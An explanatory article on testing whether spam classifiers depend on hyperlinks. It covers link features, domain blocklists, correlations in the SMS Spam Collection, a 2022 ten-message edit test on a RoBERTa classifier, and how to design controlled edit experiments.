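# Testing whether a spam classifier depends on hyperlinks

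## How spam classifiers use links, and when a link is a shortcut

A spam classifier is a program that sorts incoming email into spam (unsolicited or harmful messages) and ham (legitimate messages). Most classifiers learn the distinction from examples. Their developers collect and label messages, train a model on most of them, and count its mistakes on the rest, called the test set.

Links are especially important in spam classification because most spam tries to get its reader to visit a website. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), the programmer Paul Graham found web addresses in about 95% of the spam sent to him. A model trained on a mailbox like his could score well in testing by treating nearly every link as a sign of spam. This would not be apparent from the score alone, because the test messages come from the same mailbox. Whether a classifier can do this, and how anyone would notice, depends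 on how it turns a message into a decision.

### From message to label

Software first extracts the message's features, which are measurable properties such as the words it contains. A model turns the features into a score, and comparing the score with a threshold determines the label.

The word-weighting filter is the easiest design to follow by hand. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, started from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 ham messages and split all of them, headers and HTML included, into tokens: runs of letters, digits and a few other characters. Each token then received a spam probability

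p = s / (s + h)

where s is the token's number of occurrences in spam divided by the number of spam messages, and h is twice its number of occurrences in ham divided by the number of ham messages, with both capped at 1. The doubling is a deliberate bias against false positives, that is, ham that ends up in the spam folder. Graham kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99. For a new message the filter picks the fifteen tokens whose p lies farthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

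P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

A message with P above 0.9 is spam.

This filter splits each link into ordinary tokens. For example, http://www.27meg.com/foo, an address in Graham's essay, becomes "http", "www", "27meg", "com" and "foo". Because "http" appears in links to any site and "27meg" only in links to one, the filter can use both link presence (whether a message contains any link) and link identity (the domain the link points to). These properties are easy to confuse, but a classifier can depend on one and ignore the other.

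In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) marked tokens that occur inside a web address. The word "free" then had a spam probability of 0.65 in the body of a message and 0.91 inside an address. If every other token is neutral, the message has the same spam probability as "free", so moving the word from the text into the link raises the message above the 0.9 threshold.

Anyone can open this kind of filter's table of probabilities and look up how much a link counts. A fine-tuned language model has no such table. RoBERTa and its relatives are neural networks first trained on large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning trains them further on a specific job, here on labelled emails. *AURA* (Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun, 2026) fully describes a recent filter that uses the small model DistilBERT for its text half. The software strips the HTML tags, splits the text into tokens and keeps the first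 256. DistilBERT then computes a list of numbers for each token that depends on all the other tokens. A small final classifier uses the numbers for a special marker token, which represent the whole message, to compute a probability of spam. A message with a probability of 0.5 or more is labelled spam.

In a neural text model, "http" has no fixed weight. An address might strongly affect the classification after a request to confirm a password and barely affect it after the minutes of a meeting, and nobody can determine this by reading the network's millions of parameters. Preprocessing can also remove links before the text reaches the model. If the text is cut off after 256 tokens, an address in the footer of a long newsletter may be lost, and if HTML tags are stripped, any address inside a tag is removed with it. Editing a link that preprocessing removes doesn't change the model's input.

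Large mail providers add other layers of checks around their classifiers. According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 first checks the sender's reputation, which rejects most spam, and then checks for malware. Microsoft lists content filtering as one of four layers in its Defender product, alongside protection at the network edge, sender intelligence and checks after delivery. For Gmail, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists the sending IP address, domains and subdomains, the authentication of bulk senders and user feedback as signals. Kumaran managed Gmail's security products at the time, so the list is first-hand, but it doesn't include weights or specify how much a link in the body counts. An outside observer sees only which folder a message lands in, and can't tell from that alone whether a newsletter full of links went to spam because of its links or because of the server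 that sent it.

### Looking up the domain

Besides reading a link as text, many filters look up its domain. A filter can check every link in a message against a domain blocklist, a shared database of domains with a bad record. SURBL operates one such list and describes the procedure in its *Implementation Guidelines*. The filter extracts the domain from the link and puts it in front of the list's own name, as in domainundertest.com.multi.surbl.org. It then sends the combined name as an ordinary query to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The domain is on the list if the query returns an address, and isn't if the reply is that no such name exists. SURBL also tells users to keep a local list of exempt domains, such as google.com, to avoid unnecessary queries.

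Spamhaus, which runs another widely used list, does not publish its criteria for listing a domain. Its *Frequently asked questions* explain that a domain must match several criteria to be listed, that most listings are automatic, and that they expire once the domain stops matching. Spamhaus also says that a domain with no history starts with a "poor" reputation, because unknown domains have turned out riskier than known ones. The list contains hostnames, not full addresses, so two pages on the same host get the same result.

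A filter doesn't have to classify a message as spam just because it contains a link on a blocklist. Spamhaus' *SMTP session phases* advises operators to count a listed link against the message when scoring it. Apache SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, adds up points from many rules, and its *URIDNSBL* plugin makes the blocklist lookup one of them.

This kind of lookup depends on which domain a link points to, so a link to an unlisted domain adds no more to the score than having no link. The exception is a brand-new domain, which a filter may treat differently because spammers register domains faster than the lists can catch them. *Boosting URL Detection with Syntactic Features in Spam Emails* (Scherz, 2025) describes a filter from the German company Net at Work that temporarily rejects any email linking to a domain new to the filter. The sending server usually retries within 15 minutes,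 and in the meantime the filter gathers data on the domain and classifies it. An experimenter who invents a new domain for a harmless test link could trigger this rejection and wrongly conclude that the filter penalizes links in general.

Some rules are based on the form of a link. Microsoft's *Advanced Spam Filter (ASF) settings in EOP* include options that raise a message's spam score if it has images from remote websites, or links with a numeric IP address instead of a domain name. These are crude signals, and Microsoft leaves them out of its default, Standard and Strict policies, so an administrator has to switch them on.

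### AURA: a filter that may stop at the link

AURA, the filter that Berjawi and colleagues built, gives links a larger role than any of the systems above. It can label an email from its web addresses alone, without processing the text. It uses features of the address string rather than a blocklist: the string's length and randomness, its count of hyphens, digits and other symbols, whether it uses HTTPS, and a numerical summary of the whole string from a small language model. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, turns these features into a probability p that the email is spam.

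The next step measures how uncertain that probability is, with the binary entropy

U = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and 1 when p is 0.5. On their validation data Berjawi and colleagues settled on three limits. An email is spam at once if p exceeds 0.80 and U is below 0.50, and ham at once if p is under 0.20 and U is below 0.50. All other emails with links go on to the text model, which gets p as an additional input, and the final score is the plain average of the two probabilities. The limit on U is the one that bites. U drops below 0.50 only when p is above about 0.89 or below about 0.11, so an email with p = 0.85 still gets a reading of its text. But the text then has to score below 0.15 for the email to count as ham. An email with no link skips all this and goes straight to the text model.

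Berjawi and colleagues tested AURA on two collections that it had not trained on. One contained phishing emails (messages that try to steal passwords or money) and ordinary ham, and the link stage alone classified 23% of its messages. The other contained bulk spam and ham, and the link stage alone classified 55%. The complete system's macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weighs spam and ham equally and has a maximum of 1, was 0.950 on the first collection and 0.944 on the second. The text model alone scored 0.918 and 0.909, so using links raised the score on both.

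The link classifier did very badly on its own, scoring 0.459 on the phishing set and 0.334 on the bulk set. A filter that gave every message the same label would get the second score on a set split evenly between spam and ham. The low scores are probably due more to emails without links than to the links themselves, since this version had no special handling for those emails and had to judge them from an empty input. A more serious concern is that some of the gain from links may come from a difference in age between the ham and the spam. The ham in both collections comes from the Enron corpus, the mail of a company that collapsed in 2001, while the spam dates from 2015 to 2025, and web addresses changed a lot in between.

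### When a link is a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. By extension, a feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data without defining it, so a classifier that relies on it makes mistakes when the correlation changes. Here, a classifier relies on a feature if its output changes when someone changes that feature while keeping the rest of the message as fixed as possible.

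In 2002, Graham predicted that once filters had removed every sales pitch, spam would look like "Thought you should check out the following" followed by a link. A colleague sharing a paper could write the same message. The spam and the ham would then have identical text, and apart from the headers, only the link's destination would distinguish them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the word-weighting filter would treat the colleague's message. In one mailbox, "http" occurs once in 95 of every 100 spam messages and once in 1 of every 100 ham messages. Then s is 0.95, h is 0.02, and the token's spam probability is 0.98. If the colleague's other words are neutral, the filter classifies the message as spam. The link is fair evidence in that mailbox, where a message with a link is nearly always spam. In a research group, spam looks the same, but 60 of every 100 ham messages contain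 a link. There h reaches its cap of 1, the probability is 0.49, and the link has almost no effect. If someone trains the filter on the first mailbox and installs it in the research group, it still gives every link 0.98. That number is now a shortcut, because much of the group's ham also contains links.

The transplanted filter may also rely on the link even when the link doesn't change the label. Suppose the message also contains the colleague's name, which has a spam probability of 0.01. The combined score is then about 0.32, and the filter delivers the message. Without the link, the score falls to 0.01. The label stays the same, so an experimenter who looked only at labels would miss the filter's reliance on the link.

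Discussions of this subject often confuse three questions: whether links correlate with spam in the data, whether the classifier uses links, and whether that use is a mistake. Researchers can measure the correlation by counting links in spam and legitimate messages, without a classifier. A strong correlation doesn't prove that the classifier uses links, because words like "unsubscribe" may carry the same information and the model may rely on those instead. A classifier can also use links without a correlation in the training data, for example by checking a blocklist that includes a domain found in no training message. Establishing use requires changing the link and observing the output, or knowing the classifier's design, as with AURA.

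Whether a filter is wrong to rely on links depends on the mail it will handle and how much harm its errors do. Graham found that filtering on the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and only 1.2% of his legitimate email. The correlation is strong enough that a filter using it would be right most of the time, but he still thought such rules inadequate, because for most people losing a legitimate email is about ten times worse than receiving a spam.

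Link identity is usually the better basis for a decision, but it can also fail. Suppose the colleague's paper is on a university server that criminals have broken into and use for phishing pages. Spamhaus lists such hosts under separate codes for abused legitimate sites and advises operators to score them differently from domains that spammers own. The listing is accurate and the filter is designed to consult it, but the colleague's email is still ham.

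## What the training data shows, and the ten-message test of 2022

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) examined whether links correlate with spam in a collection of text messages and whether a classifier trained on those messages uses the links. Their software found more links in the spam than in the ham. They then removed the links from ten harmless messages of their own, and the classifier changed its label for all ten.

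### Links in the SMS Spam Collection

The SMS Spam Collection is a public set of 5,574 English text messages, of which 13.4% are spam. Its compilers put it together from four sources, listed in UFSCar's *SMS Spam Collection*, the dataset's page at a Brazilian university:

| Source | Ham | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| NUS SMS Corpus (National University of Singapore) | 3,375 | 0 |
| SMS Spam Corpus v0.1 Big | 1,002 | 322 |
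| Caroline Tag's PhD thesis | 450 | 0 |
| Grumbletext, a British consumer forum | 0 | 425 |
| Total | 4,827 | 747 |

About 79% of the ham comes from sources that contributed no spam, and 57% of the spam comes from a source that contributed no ham. So anything that distinguishes students in Singapore from advertisers in Britain also helps distinguish ham from spam. In a copy of the collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, the second message reads "Ok lar... Joking wif u oni", and the third offers tickets for the FA Cup final of May 2005. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which also distributes the collection, most Grumbletext users complained about spam without quoting it, so the compilers had to scan hundreds of web pages to find the messages.

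Links are rare in this collection. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on smishing (phishing by text message), found them in 1.94% of the messages and reports that 98.14% of those messages were spam. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | With a link | Without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 106 | 641 |
| Ham | 2 | 4,825 |

Links occur in about 14% of the spam and 0.04% of the ham. The odds ratio compares the odds that a message is spam when it has a link with the same odds when it has none:

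(106 / 2) / (641 / 4,825) ≈ 400

The figure is imprecise because so few ham messages have links. An approximate 95% interval runs from 100 to 1,600.

Other researchers counted more links in the ham. *Detection and Prevention of Smishing Attacks* (2025) reports links in 0.27% of ham messages, or about 13, and in 25% of smishing messages, which makes the odds ratio about 124. But this comparison includes only the smishing messages that the researchers picked out of the spam by hand. *Machine Learning Driven Smishing Detection Framework for Mobile Security* (2024), which reports the same totals and rates, mentions that 71 of the 362 smishing messages came from Pinterest.

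Both counts may miss links in the ham, because the Singapore researchers' software replaced every web address with the code `<URL>`. *Creating a Live, Public Short Message Service Corpus* (2011) explains that they did this to protect the contributors' privacy. One of the first hundred messages in the Hugging Face copy offers gossip about an actress and ends with the code in place of a link. It is labeled ham, and the column that flags links gives it a 0.

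The masking also affects a classifier, because the code doesn't look like a web address. Strings such as "http" and "www" are a sign of spam in this collection partly because someone removed them from 70% of the ham but left them in the spam.

### The correlation in other collections

The same review gives link counts for other sets of text messages, and the odds ratios calculated from them vary enormously:

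| Collection | Spam with a link | Ham with a link | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Dataset (several sources, including the SMS Spam Collection) | 40% | 0.05% | 1,400 |
| SMS Spam Collection | 14% | 0.04% | 400 |
| RevisedIndian (English, Hindi, Telugu) | 72% | 17% | 12 |
| Bangla Barta (Bengali) | 29% | 7.5% | 5 |
| ExAIS (Nigeria) | 6% | 2% | 3 |
| Bengali SMS Spam | 6% | 7.5% | 0.8 |

In the last collection, links are slightly more common in ham than in spam. Most of the ham links lead to government websites or a phone company's promotions. In a Portuguese-language collection from Mozambique, none of the 31 messages with links are smishing. The scammers there gave phone numbers instead.

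Email falls in the middle. In a 2006 collection of 33,715 emails, roughly half of them spam, a third of the messages had links, and 80% of the messages with links were spam, which gives an odds ratio between 7 and 8. A classifier that learned from the SMS Spam Collection how strongly a link indicates spam would greatly overestimate it for email.

Spam has also changed since the mid-2000s. Many of the older messages ask the reader to phone a number or reply with a code word, and few include a link. *Clues in Tweets* (2022) gathered 21,918 spam texts that people had reported on Twitter, and 65% of them had at least one link. A rise like this makes links a more useful signal if the share of ham with links stays the same. But phone companies, banks and delivery services also send links, and the SMS Spam Collection has almost no such messages.

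### Why 99% accuracy doesn't rule out a link rule

Imagine a classifier that labels every message with a link as spam and makes no other mistakes. On the whole SMS Spam Collection it gets only the two ham messages with links wrong, so its accuracy is 99.96%. If the higher count of 13 is right, its accuracy is still 99.8%. In general, the rule adds this much to the error rate:

share of ham in the test set × share of that ham with a link

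Ham makes up 86.6% of the data, so this error alone would push accuracy below 99% only if more than 1.15% of the ham contained a link, and the true share is far smaller. Developers also usually test on only part of the data. If they set aside a random fifth of the collection, there is a 64% chance that it contains neither of the two ham messages with links, in which case this error does not lower the measured accuracy.

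The same classifier would do much worse on other mail. In the RevisedIndian collection, 574 of the 4,567 messages are ham with a link, so the classifier's accuracy could not exceed 87%. If 60% of the ham had links, as in the invented research group described earlier, and ham still made up 86.6% of the messages, accuracy would fall to 48%.

High accuracy isn't evidence that a classifier relies on links either. A filter that used only the link rule and called everything else ham would classify 88.5% of the collection correctly, compared with 86.6% for one that called every message ham. Since 86% of the spam has no link, a classifier with 99% accuracy must recognize most spam by other means. Its accuracy also doesn't show how it treats a link in an otherwise ordinary message.

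### How a language model found the cue

Zhong and colleagues set out to build software that could compare two sets of texts and describe the difference in plain English, not to study links. They wanted to automate this work because people take a long time to read hundreds of samples. Their system has a proposer that suggests descriptions and a verifier that checks them on more samples.

The proposer is a version of GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. Its prompt contains five messages from each group, followed by an unfinished sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3 completes the sentence, and the software cuts the completion off at the first comma or full stop so that it makes only one claim.

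Five messages are a small sample, and many spam messages resemble ham. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier, RoBERTa-Large, to tell the groups apart and used its confidence to select clear examples. They drew messages from the most confident 5%, the most confident 20%, and the full set. For each pool, they made ten random prompts and took two completions per prompt, which gave 60 candidate descriptions in total.

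This selection step may have helped the system find links. Five randomly chosen spam messages from the SMS Spam Collection have a 53% chance of including at least one link. If the classifier was especially confident about messages with links, those messages would appear in the prompts more often.

To rank the candidates, Zhong and colleagues define the classification accuracy of a description. Let x₁ be a random message from the spam and x₀ a random message from the ham. The function h(x₁, x₀) equals 1 if people would judge that the description fits x₁ better than x₀, and 0 otherwise. Then

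CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)]

where E stands for the average over all such pairs. A description that separates the groups perfectly has a CA of 1.

Asking people about every pair would be expensive, so a second language model, UnifiedQA, answers in their place. For a description s, the software asks whether the first message fits s better than the second, and records V = 1 for yes and 0 for no. It then swaps the two messages and asks again, to cancel out any tendency to say yes:

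ĥ(x₁, x₀) = ½ × (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

If only the spam message has a link, a correct verifier gives 1 for the description "has more links". If neither message has one, both answers should be the same and the result is ½. The software averages this value over 400 random pairs for each candidate description and keeps the five with the highest averages.

Both models needed fine-tuning for these jobs. To create the training data, Zhong and colleagues wrote 302 descriptions with GPT-3's help, had GPT-3 generate texts to fit them, and paid crowdworkers to remove the texts that didn't fit. On 54 classification datasets with known descriptions, the best version of the system produced a matching or nearly matching description among its top five in 76% of cases. A smaller GPT-3 without the fine-tuning or the verifier did so in 7%.

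For the spam data, the system's output included the description that the spam group "has a higher number of hyperlinks". With the counts above and a perfect verifier, this description would score only about 0.57 on CA, the system's own measure, because in most pairs neither message has a link. The odds ratio makes the difference look much larger because it measures how informative a link is when there is one, whereas CA also depends on how often there is one.

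Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the actual verifier checked for links less reliably than a simple rule would, and that the much larger proposer contributed most to the result. The statement is therefore best treated as a good guess about the data, which the link counts confirm, but not yet as a finding about any classifier.

### Ten messages with and without links

To find out whether links affected a classifier, Zhong and colleagues tested a RoBERTa-Large model that had been fine-tuned on the spam data and was 99% accurate on messages from the same source. The model classified ten of their own research messages, all containing web addresses, as spam. When they removed the addresses, it classified all ten as ham.

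The classifier accepted the same messages once the addresses were removed, so their unfamiliar style was not enough to make it label them as spam. Style could have been the cause because messages between researchers differ from the texts of Singaporean students in length, vocabulary and tone.

The flip rate is the share of edited messages whose predicted label changes, here ten out of ten. The exact 95% interval for the underlying rate starts at the value f for which ten flips in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

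f¹⁰ = 0.025, so f ≈ 0.69

All ten labels flipped, which is compatible with any flip rate from about 69% to 100%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, checks whether labels changed in one direction more often than chance would explain. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of all ten changing the same way would be 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.002. Ten messages are enough to show that the edit affected this classifier, but too few to measure the flip rate precisely.

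Both calculations treat the messages as independent draws from a larger population. The ten messages came from one research group and may have had similar wording or linked to similar sites. If they carried only as much information as three independent messages, the interval would start at 29%. Zhong and colleagues report no control edits, so neither calculation can show whether deleting something other than a link would have had the same effect.

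Zhong and colleagues put it more strongly, writing in the paper's introduction that models trained on this dataset "always consider hyperlinks to be spam" and in their conference slides that RoBERTa classifies a message as spam "whenever it sees a hyperlink". Even to raise the lower end of the 95% interval to 99%, they would have needed about 370 flips in a row. They also refer to "models" in the plural, but they tested only one fine-tuned model.

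Fine-tuning the same network twice can produce classifiers that respond differently to the same edit. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) trained a language model three times on the same task, changing only the random starting conditions. In one of their edit tests, the error rate averaged 46%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between runs. A second fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large might have changed its prediction on eight of the ten messages, or on all ten.

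The classifier probably learned from the SMS Spam Collection, but it could have learned from an older, smaller corpus that is now part of that collection. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2006 article on SMS filtering where they describe the test, but they cite a 2013 article by Almeida and others in their list of datasets.

Removing a whole address also removes its domain, so the test can't directly separate the effect of having a link from the effect of linking to a particular domain. But the SMS Spam Collection contains only 54 different domains, and a research group's links would probably lead to none of them. If the classifier was trained on that collection, it more likely reacted to the form of a web address than to a domain it had learned to associate with spam.

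Adding a link to these legitimate messages was enough to make the classifier label them as spam. The classifier can also detect spam without links, since it could not otherwise have reached 99% accuracy on the SMS Spam Collection. Zhong and colleagues did not test it on real spam with the links removed. The 2022 result is thus strong evidence that one model relies on links when it classifies one kind of legitimate message.

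### When a correlation counts as spurious

Zhong and colleagues call the link a shortcut. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give a general argument for why it would be one in *Competency Problems*. They claim that no single simple feature should reveal the answer in a task that requires understanding language. For example, the word "amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but it can be sarcastic or follow a "not", so a competent reader reads the rest of the sentence.

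They define a competency problem as one where every feature, taken alone, leaves all labels equally likely. With two labels, y for the label and xᵢ for the presence of feature i, this means

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every i

By this standard, any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even if it is real and useful in the dataset.

Gardner and colleagues explain how such correlations arise with a simple model of biased data collection. Someone draws examples from a balanced source, and whenever feature i appears with the "wrong" label, they discard the example with probability r and draw another. Among the examples they keep that contain the feature, the expected share with the "right" label is

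1 / (2 − r)

which rises from 0.5 with no discarding to 1 when they discard every such example. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring the share back to 0.5. It only makes the bias easier to detect.

Masking links in the Singapore corpus had a similar effect, although it removed the links rather than the messages. If spam and ham were weighted equally, 99.7% of the messages with links in the SMS Spam Collection would be spam, an r of 0.997. Adding another 100,000 ham messages with masked links would not correct this imbalance.

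The model also leads to a statistical test. For a feature that occurs n times, with a share p̂ of those occurrences under one label, the test computes

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p₀ is the share expected if the feature carried no information. For links in the SMS Spam Collection, n is 108, p̂ is 0.98, and p₀ is most sensibly the overall share of spam, 0.134. This gives a z of about 26. Gardner and colleagues tested some 28,000 words at once in one of their datasets, and even with a strict correction for that many comparisons, a z of about 5 would be significant.

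Earlier researchers had looked mainly for words that almost always occur with one label. The z-score also picks up very common words that occur slightly more often with one label, such as "for" and "to". Gardner and colleagues then checked whether such words influence a trained model. They gave one-word inputs to models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In a model trained on a large dataset, words with high z-scores raised the probability of the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with low z-scores did. The difference was only 2 points in a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues point out, so the figures may not carry over to whole sentences.

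It is debatable whether Gardner and colleagues' standard suits a spam filter. They want to know whether a machine understands language, and they accept that relying on the word "amazing" is sensible if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately. A spam filter has a similar goal, which is to sort mail accurately. Friedman and colleagues describe an opposing view from Jacob Eisenstein, who argued in 2022 that correlations between words and labels arise naturally in most language tasks, and that deciding which ones could do harm takes knowledge of the field.

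Eisenstein's position fits spam better. Under the strict definition, even the word-weighting filter that uses "http" in a mailbox where nearly all links are spam has learned something spurious, even though this helps its owner. There is more specific evidence against relying on the link in the SMS Spam Collection, because someone masked links in the ham and the correlation shrinks or reverses in other collections. Neither fact can be seen from a z-score of 26. Gardner and colleagues themselves note that some strong correlations in their data are not artifacts, because the feature does determine the answer.

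### From a correlation to its use

A count can also miss links if it searches for only one form, such as "http", because others appear as "www", bare domains or addresses with a stray space in the middle. Friedman and colleagues developed a way to find such groups of expressions automatically. Their software learns a grammar from the training texts, without using the labels, and uses it to break each text into nested phrases. The software then ranks the phrases by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a phrase is present reduces uncertainty about the label.

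In a set of film reviews, one category of the grammar grouped ratings written as "3/10", "my grade: d" and "1/2 from ****". The negative ratings in this category appeared in 429 reviews, 97% of which were negative. Someone searching only for numbers out of ten would have missed part of this pattern. Friedman and colleagues did not apply the method to spam, where it might group different forms of web address in the same way. Links might not rank near the top, though. In the SMS Spam Collection, knowing whether a message has a link removes only about 0.05 of the 0.57 bits of uncertainty about its label, again because so few messages have one.

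Even a complete list of correlations doesn't show how much a classifier uses each one, and the classifier may ignore some. Friedman and colleagues measured this for the same three-way task on sentence pairs. When the second sentence replaced an adjective with its opposite, such as "black" with "white", 77% of the training pairs were labeled contradictions. When it added an adjective, 72% were labeled neutral. These two correlations are almost equally strong. But when the researchers edited sentence pairs to introduce each pattern without making its usual label correct, the classifier wrongly gave that label to 71% of the pairs with opposite adjectives and 46% of those with added ones.

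They also compared the classifier's accuracy on existing, unedited pairs that contained a pattern. Accuracy was lower on the exceptions, the pairs without the pattern's usual label, than on pairs with it. The gap was 20 percentage points for opposite adjectives and 25 for added adjectives, the reverse of the order in the edit test. The exceptions may have been harder for other reasons, which is less of a problem when the same sentences appear with and without the pattern.

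This comparison is barely possible for links in the SMS Spam Collection, because the most recent count found only two ham messages with links. To test how a classifier treats such messages, an experimenter has to add links to ham or bring in messages from elsewhere, as Zhong and colleagues did.

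## How to build an edit test with controls

An edit test compares a classifier's predictions on a message and on an edited copy that differs in one chosen feature. The experimenter states a hypothesis, chooses messages and edits, checks the edited text, runs the classifier on every version, and analyses the results pair by pair. The edits should include controls, which the ten-message test of 2022 lacked.

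### The hypothesis and the messages

The hypothesis has to specify whether the classifier responds to the presence of a link or to which link it is, because the two need different edits. For example, an experimenter testing presence might predict that adding a harmless link to an office email makes the classifier label it as spam, while one testing identity might predict that an email gets a higher spam probability when its link goes to an unfamiliar domain instead of a familiar one. Both predictions include a direction, and writing it down in advance keeps the experimenter from adopting whichever direction the results show.

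Adding a link to a ham message can show whether a link is enough to produce a spam label, and removing the link from a spam message can show whether its label depends on the link. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) made the same distinction for single words in reviews and online comments in *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*. They used existing texts, each available only with or without a given word, so they had to estimate what label the other version would have had. Their estimate assumes that a word never pushes the label in opposite directions in different sentences. An experimenter with access to a classifier doesn't need this assumption, because she can write the other version and run the classifier on it.

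The messages should be a random sample of the mail that the classifier will handle, excluding any it trained on. They should also cover several kinds of mail, because the surrounding text can change the result a great deal. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) tested a RoBERTa-Large model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, to see whether pairs that share most of their words mislead it. On one set of such pairs, where the second sentence did not follow from the first, the model was right 56.2% of the time. On another high-overlap set, it was right 93.6% of the time. The first set also contained constructions that were rare in the training data. Likewise, a test that adds links only to research emails can't separate the effect of the link from the effect of combining it with an unfamiliar style.

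### Five edits

The examples below start from two invented messages. The ham message is "Minutes from Tuesday are in the shared folder." The spam message is "Your parcel is waiting. Click here to pay the fee:" followed by `http://parcel-fee.example/a81`.

| Edit | Change to the message | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the link | The spam message ends at "pay the fee:" | Whether the spam label depends on the address |
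| Add a link to ham | `http://library.example/notes/2231` follows "folder." | Whether an address is enough to produce a spam label |
| Swap the domain | `parcel-fee` becomes `city-choir` | The effect of link identity, with a link present in both versions |
| Replace the link with a neutral token | `[link]` takes the place of the address | The effect of the address itself, with its place in the sentence kept |
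| Make a placebo edit | "The kettle is back in the kitchen" follows "folder." | How much any addition of this size moves the prediction |

Deletion is the simplest edit, but as in the ten-message test, it can't separate link presence from link identity.

When adding links to ham, the experimenter should use several harmless, well-established sites so that the result doesn't depend on one domain. The position of the links also matters, since some filters cut off the end of long messages.

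The swap tests whether the classifier depends on which domain a link uses. The new domain should resemble the old one in length and punctuation, as `city-choir` resembles `parcel-fee`. For a classifier that only reads text, a good set of replacements includes domains from the training spam, from the training ham, and from neither. For a filter with a blocklist, the swap also changes the result of the lookup. A later section describes paired emails sent to Gmail that include a swap of this kind.

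A neutral token keeps the sentence intact, but it has to be neutral for the classifier being tested. `<URL>` would be a bad choice for a model trained on the SMS Spam Collection, because that dataset uses it to mask links in ham messages. Replacing a link with `<URL>` could lower the spam probability even if the link itself had no effect.

The kettle sentence has 33 characters, the same number as the library link. A stricter placebo is "file: library example, notes 2231", which also has 33 characters and repeats most of the link's words and all its digits, but is not formatted as an address. Comparing the two placebos measures the effect of the words and digits, and comparing the stricter one with the link measures the effect of the address format. For a neural model, the placebo should also match the link's token count, since the tokenizer often splits an address into many short pieces.

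For deletions, the placebo removes text of similar length from elsewhere in the spam message and leaves the link in place. The removed text shouldn't contain an obvious spam cue, such as "free" or a price, or the placebo will test that cue instead.

### What else changes with the link

Deleting the library link from a message removes four digits, four slashes, a colon and a full stop, and makes the message 33 characters shorter. Any of these changes could affect a classifier. Length alone can account for most of an apparent effect. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) tested a measure of how alike online comments are by replacing every comment with a random one of similar length, which erased the original topic, author and date. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the difference between political groups that the original analysis had found.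 The same control works for a spam classifier.

Deleting a link can also leave a dangling phrase, such as "Click here to pay the fee:" with nothing after it, and the classifier may react to the oddness. Deleting the phrase too would remove more than the link, and "click here" is itself a spam cue. The experimenter can solve this problem by comparing three versions of the message: the original, one without the address, and one without either the address or the phrase. The first two differ only in the address, and the last two differ only in the phrase.

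An edit may also change the correct label. A request to confirm a password on a fake website is phishing, but without the address it may be harmless or meaningless, so a classifier that changes its label to ham isn't necessarily wrong. This problem is easier to avoid when adding links to ham. Meeting minutes are still ham if the added link goes to a library, but not if it goes to a page that steals passwords.

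The edited text may also resemble nothing in the training data, in which case the model's output partly reflects its random starting weights (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*). Mask tokens, which hide words from a language model during its general training, don't avoid this problem, because a masked sentence resembles the data from general training but not the data from fine-tuning (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022, *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*). *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared several kinds of replacement. For an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma model, texts with erased words or mask tokens often counted as unlike its normal input, but texts with replacements written by a language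 model did not.

### Letting a language model write the edit

A fluent replacement can introduce another spam cue. For example, a language model filling the gap after "Click here to pay the fee:" might write a phone number. Balkır and colleagues faced the same problem with hate speech classifiers. They fine-tuned their gap-filling model only on neutral text, because a model also trained on hateful text could supply a hateful replacement and cause the label they were trying to explain. The equivalent in a link test is to fine-tune the gap-filling model only on ham.

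Language models also make changes that nobody requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this with reward models, which score the answers of other language models. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4o to change whether a film review began with a vowel and to leave everything else alone. After the rewrite, the score of a review full of misspellings rose from −7.6 to −5.6. It rose because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, not because the opening letter had changed.

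Their solution is to rewrite twice. They asked GPT-4o to restore the original opening, and the result, still with correct spelling, again scored −5.6. Comparing the first rewrite with the second gives the right answer of zero. For a link, the experimenter would compare

p(rewritten without the link) − p(rewritten again with the link restored)

where p is the spam probability. This works if the unrequested changes are similar in both directions and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on whether the link is there. Spam often has deliberate misspellings, so the correction could matter a lot. For most link edits, though, a short script that inserts or deletes the address is safer than a language model, since it changes nothing else.

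### Checking the edited text

A script can confirm that a deleted link is gone if it searches for "www" addresses and bare domains as well as full URLs. It should also compare the original and edited messages after preprocessing to make sure they still differ.

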